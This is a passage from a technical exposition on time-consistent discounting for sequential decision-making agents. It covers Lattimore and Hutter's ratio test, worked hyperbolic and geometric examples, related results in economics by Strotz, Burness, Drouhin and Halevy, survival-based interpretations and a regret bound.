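### Why the condition is sufficient

Suppose the condition holds and the agent is at some step t ≥ k. A policy has expected rewards R_t, R_(t+1), and so on, and its value by the weights of age k is

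R_t·d^k_t + R_(t+1)·d^k_(t+1) + … = α_k·(R_t·d^1_t + R_(t+1)·d^1_(t+1) + …)

The value of every policy at age k is therefore α_k times its value at age 1, so the same policies are best at both ages.

This argument relies only on a policy's value being a weighted sum of expected rewards, so it holds no matter how the environment depends on chance or the agent's history.

### Why the condition is necessary

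For the other direction, Lattimore and Hutter construct an environment with a single choice. At step k, the agent chooses between a reward of r at step s and a reward of 1 at a later step t. All other rewards are zero.

At any age up to k, the agent prefers the early reward if r is above its exchange rate for the two steps, and the late reward if r is below it. If the exchange rates at ages 1 and k differ, then for any r between them the agent prefers the early reward at one age and the late reward at the other, so the discount is inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter choose the r halfway between the two rates. Their text assigns the two preferences to the wrong ages, but their inequalities are correct and the proof is still valid.

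Weights of zero need separate treatment because they can make an exchange rate undefined. Suppose the weight on step t is positive at one age and zero at another, and the agent must choose between a reward of 1 at step t and no reward. At the first age only collecting the reward is optimal, while at the second both options are. Because the sets of optimal choices differ, a consistent discount must give zero weight to the same future steps at every age.

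At the remaining steps, all the weights are positive and the exchange rates must agree, so d^k_t/d^k_s = d^1_t/d^1_s for any two such steps s and t. Rearranging gives d^k_t/d^1_t = d^k_s/d^1_s. The ratio of the age-k weight to the age-1 weight is therefore the same at every such step, and α_k is that ratio. If the weights at both ages are zero for every step ahead, any positive α_k works.

The published proof has one small gap. It sets the reward r halfway between two exchange rates, but rewards can't exceed 1, and this value can if the weights increase over time, which the theory allows. For example, suppose the weights on steps 2 and 3 are 1/4 and 3/4 at age 1, and 1/4 and 1/2 at age 2. The exchange rates are then 3 and 2, so r would be 2.5.

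Dividing both rewards by r fixes the proof. The agent now chooses between a reward of 1 at step 2 and 0.4 at step 3. At age 1 it values these at 0.25 and 0.30, so it plans to wait, but at age 2 it values them at 0.25 and 0.20, so it takes the early reward. This fix always works because scaling both rewards by the same number doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

The proof in the 2011 paper doesn't need this repair. Lattimore and Hutter choose an early reward of d^1_t and a late reward of d^1_s, neither of which exceeds 1. At age 1 the agent is exactly indifferent between them, since each is worth d^1_s·d^1_t. A consistent agent must also be indifferent at age k, which is possible only if its exchange rate is the same at both ages.

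### A worked example with hyperbolic weights

With κ = 1, hyperbolic discounting gives these weights at the first two ages:

| Step t | Weight at age 1 | Weight at age 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The ratio is not constant, so the discount fails. The proof also shows how to find a choice that makes the agent reverse its plan. The exchange rate between steps 2 and 3 is 2/3 at age 1 and 1/2 at age 2, and the midpoint is 7/12.

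Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 7/12 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3. At age 1, the early reward is worth 7/12 × 1/2 = 7/24 and the late one 1/3, or 8/24, so the agent plans to wait. At age 2, the early reward is worth 7/12 and the late one 6/12, so the agent takes the early reward. Any early reward between 1/2 and 2/3 causes the same reversal.

### Verdicts on the common discounts

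The next table applies the test to each formula introduced at the start, for ages k ≥ 2 and steps t ≥ k:

| Discount | Weight at age k divided by weight at age 1 | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1 | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | (1 + κ(t − 1)) / (1 + κ(t − k)) | No |
| Summable hyperbolic | The hyperbolic ratio to the power β | No |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | δ^(1 − k)/b if t = k; δ^(1 − k) if t > k | No |
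| Receding horizon | 1 if t ≤ H; 1/0 if H < t < k + H; then 0/0 | No |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t < m; then 0/0 | Yes |
| Power | 1 | Yes |
| No discounting | 1 | Yes |

An entry of 0/0 means that the agent ignores the step at both ages, which doesn't violate time consistency. An entry of 1/0 means that the agent ignores the step at age 1 but counts it at age k, so the discount function fails the test.

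The hyperbolic ratio is 1 + κ(k − 1) at t = k and falls towards 1 as t grows. The quasi-hyperbolic ratio is the same at every step except t = k, where it is larger by a factor of 1/b, so a quasi-hyperbolic agent switches only when the earlier reward becomes available.

Hutter's calendar-time discounts, which give step t the weight γ_t/Γ_k at age k, also pass the test. The ratio of a step's weight at age k to its weight at age 1 is Γ_1/Γ_k, which may vary with k but is the same for every step t.

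A geometric discount factor that changes over time can make an agent time-inconsistent, and *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives an example. Suppose the agent applies a factor of 0.9 to every step of delay at age 1 and 0.8 at age 2. Its exchange rate between steps 2 and 3 then falls from 0.9 to 0.8. If it is offered a reward of 0.85 at step 2 or 1 at step 3, it plans at age 1 to wait, but at age 2 it takes the early reward. If each factor were instead tied to a calendar step, and the agent multiplied the same factors together at every age, its exchange rates would stay the same and the discount would pass the test.

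An agent can fail the test without ever acting against an earlier preference. With a receding horizon of 1, for example, the agent cares only about the current reward. At age 1 it is indifferent to everything from step 2 onwards, while at age 2 it prefers a larger reward at step 2. The sets of optimal policies at the two ages differ, so the discount is inconsistent by definition.

This exception arises only when one of the two ages gives no weight to any of the steps they share. If both give some weight to those steps and the test still fails, some environment produces a strict reversal. When the exchange rates differ, the two-reward choice produces one. When one age gives no weight to a step that the other counts, the agent can be offered a choice between a reward of 1 at that step and a small reward at a step that the first age does count. If the small reward is small enough, the agent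 will strictly prefer a different reward at each age.

### Building every consistent discount

The theorem also provides a recipe for time-consistent discounts. Choose any weights between 0 and 1 for age 1, and keep them at every later age:

d^k_t = d^1_t for all t ≥ k

Every time-consistent discount matrix uses a single discount curve, apart from rescaling at each age. The weights on that curve don't need to fall over time. An agent could ignore step 3, give step 10 more weight than step 4 and care about nothing after step 50. Its plans would be stable as long as it kept these weights.

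Rescaling doesn't change the agent's choices, but it can make a consistent discount hard to recognise. Suppose the weight at age k on a reward at step t is k/t. This can also be written as

k/t = 1/(1 + (t − k)/k)

which is a hyperbolic discount with κ = 1/k. But k/t is also the number k multiplied by the fixed weight 1/t, so the discount passes the test.

At age 1, the weights k/t are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, exactly the same as in the hyperbolic example. The two discounts differ only from age 2 onwards:

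| Step t | Both discounts, age 1 | Ordinary hyperbolic, age 2 | k/t, age 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

With the weights k/t, the exchange rate between steps 2 and 3 is 2/3 at both ages, so an agent offered 7/12 at step 2 or 1 at step 3 plans to wait and then does. The two agents have the same discount curve at age 1, so measuring only that curve wouldn't show which of them would keep to its plan.

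The economist Nicolas Drouhin discusses the continuous-time version of this discount in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (2019). He objects that almost all the early experiments on discounting recorded preferences at only one decision date, the same problem as in the choice between 20 and 50 dollars. To find time-inconsistency from measured discount rates, experimenters must measure the same people's rates at several decision dates.

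### What "in every environment" requires

A discount function fails the test if the agent's plans at two ages conflict in even one environment. The agent may still keep all its plans in many other environments. For example, if each action affects only the current reward, an agent that gives every future reward a positive weight will always plan to take the largest reward available at each step, whatever the weights are.

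Whether an agent reverses its plan can depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their timing. Suppose the hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 chooses between r at step 100 and 1 at step 101. The exchange rate is about 0.9901 at age 1 and 0.99 at age 2, so the agent's preferences at these two ages differ only if r falls between those rates, which are about 0.0001 apart. By age 100 the rate has fallen to 1/2. An agent that plans at age 1 and chooses again at age 100 will therefore reverse its plan for any r between 0.5 and about 0.99.

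Testing an agent in one environment can therefore show that a discount is inconsistent, but not that it is consistent. Lamont and colleagues, for example, found inconsistent actions at only one of their hyperbolic settings, although all of those settings fail the test for time consistency.

Passing the test, by contrast, guarantees that discounting won't cause a reversal in any environment the theory allows. This helps a designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate. The designer can run the test using the weights alone, without simulating the agent.

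The proof of necessity uses only simple environments with one choice and no chance events. If a discount causes no disagreement in any of these, including those that offer a choice between a reward and nothing, it causes none in any environment. These simple environments can be written as Markov decision processes, so the test is no stricter for history-based environments than for ordinary Markov decision processes. The simple environments also satisfy the condition on the distant future, even for plain hyperbolic weights, because all rewards stop after step t.

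The test is pass or fail, so a tiny rounding error in one age's weights can make a discount function fail, even though the resulting loss may be negligible.

### The same condition in continuous time

Economists found a version of this condition earlier, while studying how people spread their consumption over time. Strotz distinguished between valuing champagne on 26 September because the date is a certain distance away and valuing it because that day is one's birthday. A weight based on distance changes as the date approaches, while one based on the birthday stays the same. His discount function depended only on distance, but calendar dates could affect the pleasure itself.

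Burness (1976), in *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making*, let the discount function depend on both the decision date and the consumption date. According to Drouhin, Burness was the first to show that such a discount is time-consistent exactly when it separates into two factors:

weight = α(decision date) × β(consumption date)

This is the continuous-time counterpart of Lattimore and Hutter's condition, with α_k as the first factor and d^1_t as the second. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, also credits Burness with extending Strotz's result to discounts that depend on both dates, but describes the condition as a "multiplicative exponential function of each argument". If this means a constant rate of decline in each date, it is too narrow, because it excludes the time-consistent discount k/t. If the exponents can be any functions of the dates, the two descriptions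 agree, since any positive factor can be written as an exponential.

The separability condition was known for consumption plans 35 years before Lattimore and Hutter's first paper. They don't cite Burness, and they describe earlier work in economics as limited to weights that depend on delay. Their theorem extends the condition to agents that act in discrete steps in arbitrary environments, where rewards can depend on chance and on the whole history.

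Drouhin proved a more general version for consumption plans. In his model, a person with some initial capital earns interest at a constant rate and decides how much to consume at each future date. The satisfaction from consuming a given amount can depend on the consumption date and the decision date in any smooth way, and need not separate into a discount and a utility. The person is time-consistent if, for every interest rate and initial capital, they choose the same future consumption no matter when they make the plan.

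Drouhin showed that this holds exactly when satisfaction has the form

α(decision date) × w(c, consumption date) + a term that does not contain c

The last term adds the same amount to every plan, so it doesn't affect choices. The function w allows tastes to change with age in any way the person has taken into account from the start.

The proof uses the interest rate much as Lattimore and Hutter use the early reward. A person's planned consumption growth at each date depends on the interest rate, their discount rate and their reluctance to shift consumption between dates. If plans made at different times agree for every interest rate, neither the discount rate nor this reluctance can depend on when the person makes the plan.

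This leads to a simple test for discounts in continuous time. The discount rate is the proportional speed at which the weight falls as the reward date t moves later. For k/t, the rate is 1/t, which does not contain the decision date k, so the discount passes. For ordinary hyperbolic discounting, the rate is κ/(1 + κ(t − k)), which does contain k, so the discount fails. Drouhin also gives a consistent seasonal discount, with the weight

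(cos k + δ)/(cos t + δ), where δ > 1

If δ = 2, the person gives three times as much weight to one part of the cycle as to the opposite part, but never changes these relative weights.

Discounting for the risk of death also passes the test. Let S(t) be the probability, judged at the start, that the agent will still be alive at step t. An agent that has survived to age k will reach step t with probability S(t)/S(k). If it uses this probability as its discount weight, the ratio of its weight at age k to its weight at age 1 is S(1)/S(k), which is the same for every t. The discount is therefore consistent for any pattern of mortality. Setting S(t) = 1/t gives the discount k/t again.

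Halevy applies this idea to promises as well as lives. A promise of 110 dollars in a year might fall through, but a promise that has already held for ten years may be more likely to last another year. A person who reasons this way can prefer 100 dollars today to 110 in a year, yet prefer 110 dollars in eleven years to 100 in ten. Halevy shows that a delay of fixed length matters less to such a person the further away it is, but that the person remains time-consistent if they update the risk by Bayes' rule and otherwise discount geometrically.

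## Why geometric discounting is the only consistent sliding discount, and what age-dependence adds

A sliding discount assigns the same weight to a given delay at every age. Apart from a few boundary cases, geometric discounting is the only sliding discount that passes the ratio test. Other consistent discounts exist, but their weights must depend on the agent's age as well as the delay.

### Deriving the geometric curve

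Suppose a discount matrix is both sliding and time-consistent. Because it is sliding, the weight at age 2 on step t + 1 equals the weight at age 1 on step t, since the delay is the same:

d^2_(t+1) = d^1_t

Because it is time-consistent, the weights at age 2 are the weights at age 1 multiplied by a positive number α_2:

d^2_(t+1) = α_2·d^1_(t+1)

Lattimore and Hutter combine the two equations to get

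d^1_t = α_2·d^1_(t+1)

Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by γ = 1/α_2, so d^1_t = d^1_1·γ^(t − 1), which is geometric discounting. In their 2011 version, Lattimore and Hutter print α_1 instead of α_2. This must be a slip, since α_1 relates age 1 to itself and so equals 1.

Suppose that at age 1, an agent with a sliding discount values a reward of 1 at step 2 as much as a reward of 0.9 at step 1. At age 2, it will apply the same exchange rate between steps 2 and 3. If it is also time-consistent, it must already apply that rate at age 1, so its weight on step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The next weight must be 0.729, and so on. The first two weights therefore determine the whole curve, which must be geometric.

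A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1/9 also starts with the weights 1 and 0.9, but its third weight is 9/11, or about 0.818, instead of the geometric agent's 0.81. That difference is enough to make the hyperbolic agent reverse a plan in some environment.

### Strotz's theorem in continuous time

Strotz reached this result in 1955 for a person who can revise a consumption plan at any moment. As Lattimore and Hutter summarise his theorem, the best plan changes over time in at least one environment if the weight depends only on the delay t − k but is not proportional to γ^(t − k) for any γ between 0 and 1.

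A time-consistent agent's discount rate at date t can't depend on the decision date k. If the weight depends only on the delay, changing k while holding t fixed changes the delay, so the rate must be the same at every delay. A curve that falls at a constant proportional rate is exponential, or geometric in discrete time.

In Strotz's model, a person chooses among consumption paths without uncertainty. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts in steps, and its environment can be random and can depend on the whole history. Lattimore and Hutter expect their characterisation to carry over to continuous time almost unchanged, because continuous-time environments include those that change only at times 1, 2, 3 and so on.

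Drouhin points out that Strotz also let the pleasure from a given amount of consumption vary with the calendar date, which makes the exponential form less informative than it looks. Suppose a person discounts at 5% a year, but their pleasure from the same consumption grows at 5% a year. They will choose as if they didn't discount. Any consistent preferences in Drouhin's model can be written with an exponential discount if the pleasure function includes whatever the exponential leaves out. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential formulation a "mathematical artefact" in this case. Lattimore and Hutter's model doesn't allow this, because the environment supplies the rewards as numbers and only the discount matrix weights them.

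### Boundary cases

The derivation permits any positive γ, including values above 1, which would make later rewards count for more. The definition of a discount vector excludes those values because no weight may exceed 1. For example, with γ = 1.01 and a first weight of 0.001, the weights pass 1 at step 696. An agent with a fixed lifetime can prefer later rewards, but its discount is not sliding because the weights stop at a calendar step.

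With γ = 1, the agent doesn't discount, which passes the test wherever optimal policies exist.

If all the weights are zero, the discount is trivially consistent. A sliding, consistent discount can't mix zero and positive weights, because d^1_t = α_2·d^1_(t+1) means that one zero weight makes all the others zero.

That rules out γ = 0, which describes the fully myopic agent, with weights 1, 0, 0, … and a receding horizon of 1. This agent never reverses a plan, but it does not meet the definition because at age 1 it is indifferent about later steps.

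Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, treat this case differently. They study how much an observer can infer about an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Their discount function d depends only on delay, with d(0) = 1, and they call it temporally consistent if, for all reward sequences x and y,

Σ d(t)·x_t < Σ d(t)·y_t implies Σ d(t + n)·x_t < Σ d(t + n)·y_t for every n

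They state that this holds exactly when d(t) is proportional to γ^t for some γ in [0, 1]. They refer to Strotz and to Lattimore and Hutter for the proof.

However, the case γ = 0 fails their definition. Let x contain no rewards and y a single reward of 1 at the start. The myopic agent prefers y. If both sequences start one step later, both are worth 0, so the second inequality is false. The correct range under this definition is 0 < γ ≤ 1.

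Changing the second "<" in the definition to "≤" would make the proposition correct as stated. The shifted weights could then be any non-negative multiple of the original ones, and a multiplier of zero gives the myopic agent. Myopia therefore counts as consistent if the definition forbids only outright reversals of preference, but not if it also forbids any change between preference and indifference.

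### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Skalse and Abate's inequality can be read as comparing two reward sequences at a single decision date, with both sequences moved n steps later. Lattimore and Hutter instead keep the rewards fixed and move the decision date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates these two properties and adds a third, which explains why the first two coincide for sliding discounts.

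Write E_k(s, t) = d^k_t/d^k_s for the exchange rate at age k between steps s and t, and assume that all weights are positive. In these terms, Halevy's properties are:

| Property | What moves | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | Both rewards | E_k(s, t) = E_k(s + n, t + n) |
| Time invariance | Both rewards and the decision date | E_k(s, t) = E_(k+n)(s + n, t + n) |
| Time consistency | The decision date | E_k(s, t) = E_(k+n)(s, t) |

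Halevy proves that any two of them imply the remaining one:

- With time invariance and time consistency, E_k(s, t) = E_(k+n)(s + n, t + n) = E_k(s + n, t + n), which is stationarity.
- With stationarity and time invariance, E_k(s, t) = E_(k+n)(s + n, t + n) = E_(k+n)(s, t), which is time consistency.
- With stationarity and time consistency, E_k(s, t) = E_k(s + n, t + n) = E_(k+n)(s + n, t + n), which is time invariance.

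His own version doesn't use weights at all. It applies to any rankings of dated payments, one ranking for each decision date.

It follows that a discount can have all three properties, one of them or none, but never exactly two. Geometric discounting has all three. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting has only time invariance, a geometric discount whose factor drops from 0.9 at age 1 to 0.8 at age 2 has only stationarity, and power discounting has only time consistency. A sliding discount is time-invariant by construction, so it is time-consistent if and only if it is stationary.

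The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose someone likes an occasional glass of wine but not on consecutive days. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want one today. They will be drinking wine in nine days, so they don't want any in ten. These preferences violate stationarity, but when day ten comes the person will still agree with their earlier choice. The preferences also violate time invariance, because the person wants wine "today" now but won't on day ten. Schwarz concludes that Halevy's result tacitly assumes that the ranking of two dated goods doesn't depend on what the person gets before or after them, although Halevy denies imposing such a restriction.

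The objection doesn't affect the result about discount weights. In a history-based environment, the reward for a glass of wine can depend on what the agent drank yesterday, as in the pizza example. The weights can then be time-invariant even if the appeal of wine changes.

### Measuring all three properties in the same people

Halevy tested the three properties on first-year students in economics tutorials at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, the students chose between 100 dollars immediately and amounts from 99 to 110 dollars one week later. They also made the same choices for payments in weeks 4 and 5. In week 4, they chose between the week 4 and week 5 payments again, now that the earlier payment was immediate.

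For each set of choices, Halevy recorded the later amount at which the student switched to waiting. Equal answers to the two sets in week 0 indicate stationarity. Equal answers to the two sets with an immediate payment indicate time invariance, and equal answers to the two sets about weeks 4 and 5 indicate time consistency. The results were:

| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Repeat (59 students) |
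|---|---|---|
| All three | 41 | 22 |
| Time invariance only | 12 | 6 |
| Stationarity only | 25 | 12 |
| Time consistency only | 15 | 3 |
| None | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 56 students were time-consistent, or 48%. The share rises to 60% if answers one dollar apart count as equal.

An experimenter who questioned these students only in week 0 and assumed time invariance would have misjudged 40 of the 117. The 25 whose choices were stationary but not time-consistent would have looked consistent, and the 15 whose choices were time-consistent but not stationary would have looked inconsistent.

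The payment method in the main experiment could have made students look more consistent than they were. A coin toss decided whether their earlier or later choices about weeks 4 and 5 counted, so they could reduce their risk by giving the same answers both times. Halevy repeated the experiment with a gap of five weeks instead of four, paid only for the later choices, and didn't tell the students in advance what the later session would involve. In the repeat, 42% of students were consistent, so hedging probably doesn't explain much of the consistency in the main experiment.

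The choices are weaker evidence about how the students discount rewards, because a dollar can be worth more in one week than in another. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient when the payment was close, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but this share doesn't differ significantly from half. Of those 37, 18 had refused every later amount in at least one list with an immediate payment. Halevy suggests that such students may have been short of cash. If so, their circumstances had changed, possibly without any change in their discount weights.

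### Fixed schedules of discount rates

Governments also reuse discount curves when they compare the costs and benefits of public projects. In *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, Webb (2026) asks what principle could justify a fixed schedule of discount rates when the officials who apply it, and their priorities, change over time.

In Webb's model, the weights depend only on delay, but each decision date can have its own utility function. To isolate the weights, he asks in which of two periods an official would rather replace a worse outcome with a better one. A fixed schedule requires this preference to stay the same when the decision date and both periods move together, which Webb calls time tradeoff invariance. If the preference must also stay the same when only the decision date moves, which he calls time tradeoff consistency, the discount rate must be constant.

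The United States recommends a constant rate of 2% a year, which satisfies both conditions. The United Kingdom applies 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years, 3% for delays of 31 to 75 years and 2.5% after that, which violates time tradeoff consistency.

Suppose a British official must choose between a benefit of 100 in 40 years and one of 103.2 in 41 years, and each discount rate applies only to the years in its band. The official prefers the later benefit because it is 3.2% larger and the discount rate for the extra year is only 3%. Twenty years later, the benefits are 20 and 21 years away and the rate for the extra year is 3.5%, so the official's successor prefers the earlier one.

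This justifies exponential discounting, but only for institutions that accept both conditions. Webb leaves open whether governments should accept them. Even with a constant discount rate, policies in his model can change when a new official disagrees about which outcomes are good.

A government could have declining rates without these reversals by attaching the rates to calendar years. If the United Kingdom had fixed 3.5% for the years up to 2056, 3% for 2057 to 2101 and 2.5% after that, officials in 2026 and 2046 would apply the same discount between any two future years. The schedule would no longer be sliding, because an official in 2060 would never use the 3.5% rate.

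In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal defend this kind of solution for societies whose members discount differently. They argue that social preferences can't be stationary, but can be time-consistent if they don't have to be time-invariant. Earlier work had concluded that social preferences are generally time-inconsistent unless one person dictates them.

Suppose a society gives equal influence to two people with geometric discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Their average weights for the first four years are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.427, so the ratio of each year's weight to the previous year's rises from 0.70 to 0.76 and then 0.81. If the society restarted these weights from the current year every year, it would reverse its plans. Keeping the original weights on calendar years would prevent this, but the patient person's influence would grow, reaching 85% by the fourth year (0.729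 of the combined 0.854).

### Hyperbolic weights without reversals

A hyperbolic agent can also become consistent by attaching its weights to calendar time. The weight

d^k_t = 1/(1 + κt)

doesn't contain k, so it passes the test. Dividing it by the weight on the current step shows how the agent discounts from age k. A reward n steps ahead has the relative weight

(1 + κk)/(1 + κ(k + n)) = 1/(1 + κ_k·n), where κ_k = κ/(1 + κk)

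At every age the agent therefore has a hyperbolic curve in delay, with a coefficient κ_k that falls as it gets older.

In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise at the next step for a reward of −16, and receive a reward of 30 at the step after that. It can also go home at either of the first two steps for a reward of 0. With sliding hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so the agent abandons the plan and goes home, having already received the −1 for the membership.

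If the weights instead stay attached to the three steps, the agent still uses 1/2 and 1/3 at the second step. Exercising is then worth −8 + 10 = 2, so the agent completes the plan. The reversal occurs only when the agent restarts the discount curve at each step.

Strulik and Trimborn (2018), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Can Be Good For Your Health*, use age-anchored weights to simulate how people spend money on their health. They compare a hyperbolic person with an exponential one, adjusting the two discounts so that a constant income over the remaining 55.5 years of life has the same present value under both. For example, a constant rate of 10% a year corresponds to a hyperbolic rate that starts at about 28%, falls below 10% within seven years and ends below 2%.

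The hyperbolic person in the simulation lives about four years longer than the exponential person, because they give old age more weight. When Strulik and Trimborn add smoking to the model, the exponential person consumes about four times as much of the unhealthy good, and the gap in lifespan grows to about 14 years. These results show that a steep hyperbolic curve need not lead to neglect of the future if the person keeps to their plans. The figures depend on the model's calibration and on how Strulik and Trimborn equalise the two discounts, so they aren't estimates of how real people's discounting affects their lifespan.

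Age-anchored hyperbolic discounting also implies that people become more patient with age. Strulik and Trimborn cite several studies that support this, but other studies find that impatience rises in old age or follows a U-shape.

### Learning about an unknown risk of death

A risk of death can produce the age-anchored curve if the agent discounts each future reward by its chance of surviving to receive it and updates that chance as it ages.

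Suppose the agent faces a constant death rate λ, so that it survives for a time t after birth with probability e^(−λt). It doesn't know λ. At birth its beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean κ, which has the density (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ). Averaging the survival probability over all values of λ gives

S(t) = ∫ (1/κ)·e^(−λ/κ)·e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + κt)

This is the age-anchored hyperbolic weight. If the agent survives to age k, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by e^(−λk), because high death rates make survival less likely. Its beliefs are again exponential, but with the mean

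1/(1/κ + k) = κ/(1 + κk)

This is the coefficient κ_k. The agent discounts less steeply as it ages because its survival is evidence that the risk is low.

If the agent kept its original beliefs, it would use the coefficient κ at every age, which is ordinary hyperbolic discounting. On this interpretation, the ordinary hyperbolic agent reverses its plans because it does not update its beliefs as it survives.

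Other discounts fit the same pattern. In this table, n is the delay, and κ and H belong to the beliefs at birth:

| Belief about death | Weight at age k after updating | Weight if the agent never updates |
|---|---|---|
| Known constant risk | γ^n (geometric) | γ^n (geometric) |
| Unknown constant risk, exponential prior | 1/(1 + κ_k·n) (age-anchored hyperbolic) | 1/(1 + κn) (hyperbolic) |
| Unknown constant risk, gamma prior | 1/(1 + n/k)^β (power) | 1/(1 + n)^β (summable hyperbolic) |
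| Known date of death m | 1 if k + n < m (fixed lifetime) | 1 if n < H (receding horizon) |

The gamma distribution generalises the exponential distribution by adding a shape parameter, here β. If time starts at step 1 and the scale of the prior is 1, the agent reaches step t with probability t^(−β), which is the power discount. After surviving to age k, it assigns probability (k/(k + n))^β, or 1/(1 + n/k)^β, to surviving n more steps.

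An agent that knows when it will die has nothing to learn about the risk of death, but it must still shorten its planning horizon as that date approaches, which a receding-horizon agent never does.

Only the geometric row has the same weight in both columns. Lattimore and Hutter mention that geometric discounting can be justified by assuming the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step. Such an agent's chance of surviving a given number of further steps is the same at every age, so it can ignore its age. Drouhin notes that economists call this assumption "perpetual youth" and that it is unrealistic for people. Human death rates rise with age, so a consistent person who discounted only for mortality would eventually become less patient.

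Halevy credits explanations based on perceived risk to Sozou (1998), Azfar (1999) and his own earlier work. He suggests these explanations could account for the 15 students whose choices were only time-consistent. A student might doubt at first that the experimenter will pay, but be willing to wait another week once the payment has proved reliable. About half of the 15 were instead more impatient about the distant choice. Halevy suggests they may have expected to miss more tutorials towards the end of term.

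These explanations also assume that the agent cannot influence the risk and that it uses the survival probabilities without distorting them. If the agent could influence the risk, survival would depend on its policy and should be modelled as part of the environment. Drouhin reports that people who distort their survival probabilities generally lose time consistency, unless the distortion has a power form. For example, squaring every survival probability preserves time consistency, because the square of S(t)/S(k) still separates into one factor for t and one for k.

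### The dependence on a birth date

Any consistent discount other than a geometric one makes the agent's choices depend on its age or the calendar date. That can look arbitrary. Consider agents with age-anchored hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.2 per day, each of which can take 100 dollars now or 110 dollars tomorrow:

| Age in days | Coefficient κ_k | Value now of 110 dollars tomorrow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
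| 0 | 0.200 | 91.7 | Take 100 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 100.0 | Either |
| 10 | 0.067 | 103.1 | Wait |
| 100 | 0.010 | 109.0 | Wait |

None of these agents reverses a plan. Each plans at birth to take the 100 dollars if the offer comes before day 5 and to wait if it comes later. But a newborn agent and a ten-day-old one choose differently even if they face the same offer and the same future.

The designer must also decide when the agent's clock starts and prevent it from restarting. If a ten-day-old agent's clock were reset to zero just before the offer, the agent would take the 100 dollars and abandon its earlier plan to wait. An agent whose clock restarted at every step would be an ordinary hyperbolic agent.

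This objection has a good answer, but only if the discount weights match a real hazard that the agent faces. The ten-day-old agent has survived for ten days and the newborn has not, so they have different evidence about the risk and should choose differently. Restarting the older agent's clock would then amount to losing that evidence.

A designer may also want the agent to change with age. A fixed lifetime suits a task with a definite end, but, as Lattimore and Hutter observe, the designer must know that end in advance. Power discounting needs no end date and makes the agent more farsighted as it ages.

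Lattimore and Hutter explain why growing farsightedness can help an agent that has to learn. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. A Bayesian agent with geometric discounting explores only up to a point, because the benefits of learning more lie too far in the future. Its losses compared with always choosing the best option can therefore grow in proportion to time, while those of other algorithms grow only logarithmically. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian agent's losses grow less than proportionally to time if its discount is more farsighted.

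Geometric discounting limits how much an agent will give up to explore, whatever its age. Suppose an experiment would reveal how to gain an extra 0.1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, the later weights add up to 9 times the current one, so the agent will give up at most 0.9 now to run the experiment. With power weights and β = 2, it will give up at most 0.06 at age 1, 0.95 at age 10 and almost 10 at age 100, if giving up that much is possible. A higher γ raises the geometric agent's limit but doesn't remove it. At γ = 0.999 the limit is about 100, which the power agent reaches at about age 1,000.

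## How much inconsistency can cost

An agent that fails the test for time consistency may lose almost no value, as with a tiny rounding error, or all of it, as with a receding horizon of 2 in the delay environment. Lattimore and Hutter measure this loss as regret, which is the value, by the weights of age 1, that the agent loses by following the naive policy instead of the policy that is best at age 1. They prove that regret is small if the weights change little from each age to the next.

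### The continuity theorem

The distance between the discount vectors of two ages is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over the steps that both ages still face:

Δ(d^k, d^j) = Σ |d^k_i − d^j_i|, summed over i ≥ max(k, j)

The theorem also needs a cut-off in time. For a small number ε, the ε-effective horizon t is the first step from which no policy can expect to collect more than ε, by the weights of age 1. The condition on the distant future guarantees that such a step exists whenever ε is positive. The theorem states that

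regret ≤ ε + Δ(d^1, d^2) + Δ(d^2, d^3) + … + Δ(d^(t−1), d^t)

For example, suppose that only steps 2 and 3 can give a reward. The agent gives them the weights 0.9 and 0.81 at age 1, but from age 2 onwards it rounds 0.81 down to 0.80. Steps without rewards can't affect the regret, so the distances only need to cover these two steps. The distance between ages 1 and 2 is then 0.01 and the later distances are 0, so the agent's regret is at most 0.01.

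Suppose this agent can choose between a reward of 0.89 at step 2 and a reward of 1 at step 3. At age 1 it values them at 0.801 and 0.81, so it plans to wait. At age 2 it values them at 0.801 and 0.80, so it takes the early reward and loses 0.009 by its age-1 values. Lowering the early reward towards 8/9 brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.01, so the theorem's bound is tight in this case.

Rounding errors in many weights accumulate slowly. Suppose that only the first 100 steps can bring rewards, and that at each age the agent rounds its weights with an error of at most one millionth per weight. The weights at two successive ages then differ by at most two millionths at each step, and these differences total less than 0.01 over all steps and ages.

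### Why the theorem holds

The proof goes from one age's best plan to the next. Let π_k be the policy that follows the naive policy before step k and the plan that is best at age k from then on. Then π_1 is the best plan at age 1, and π_t matches the naive policy until late in the agent's life.

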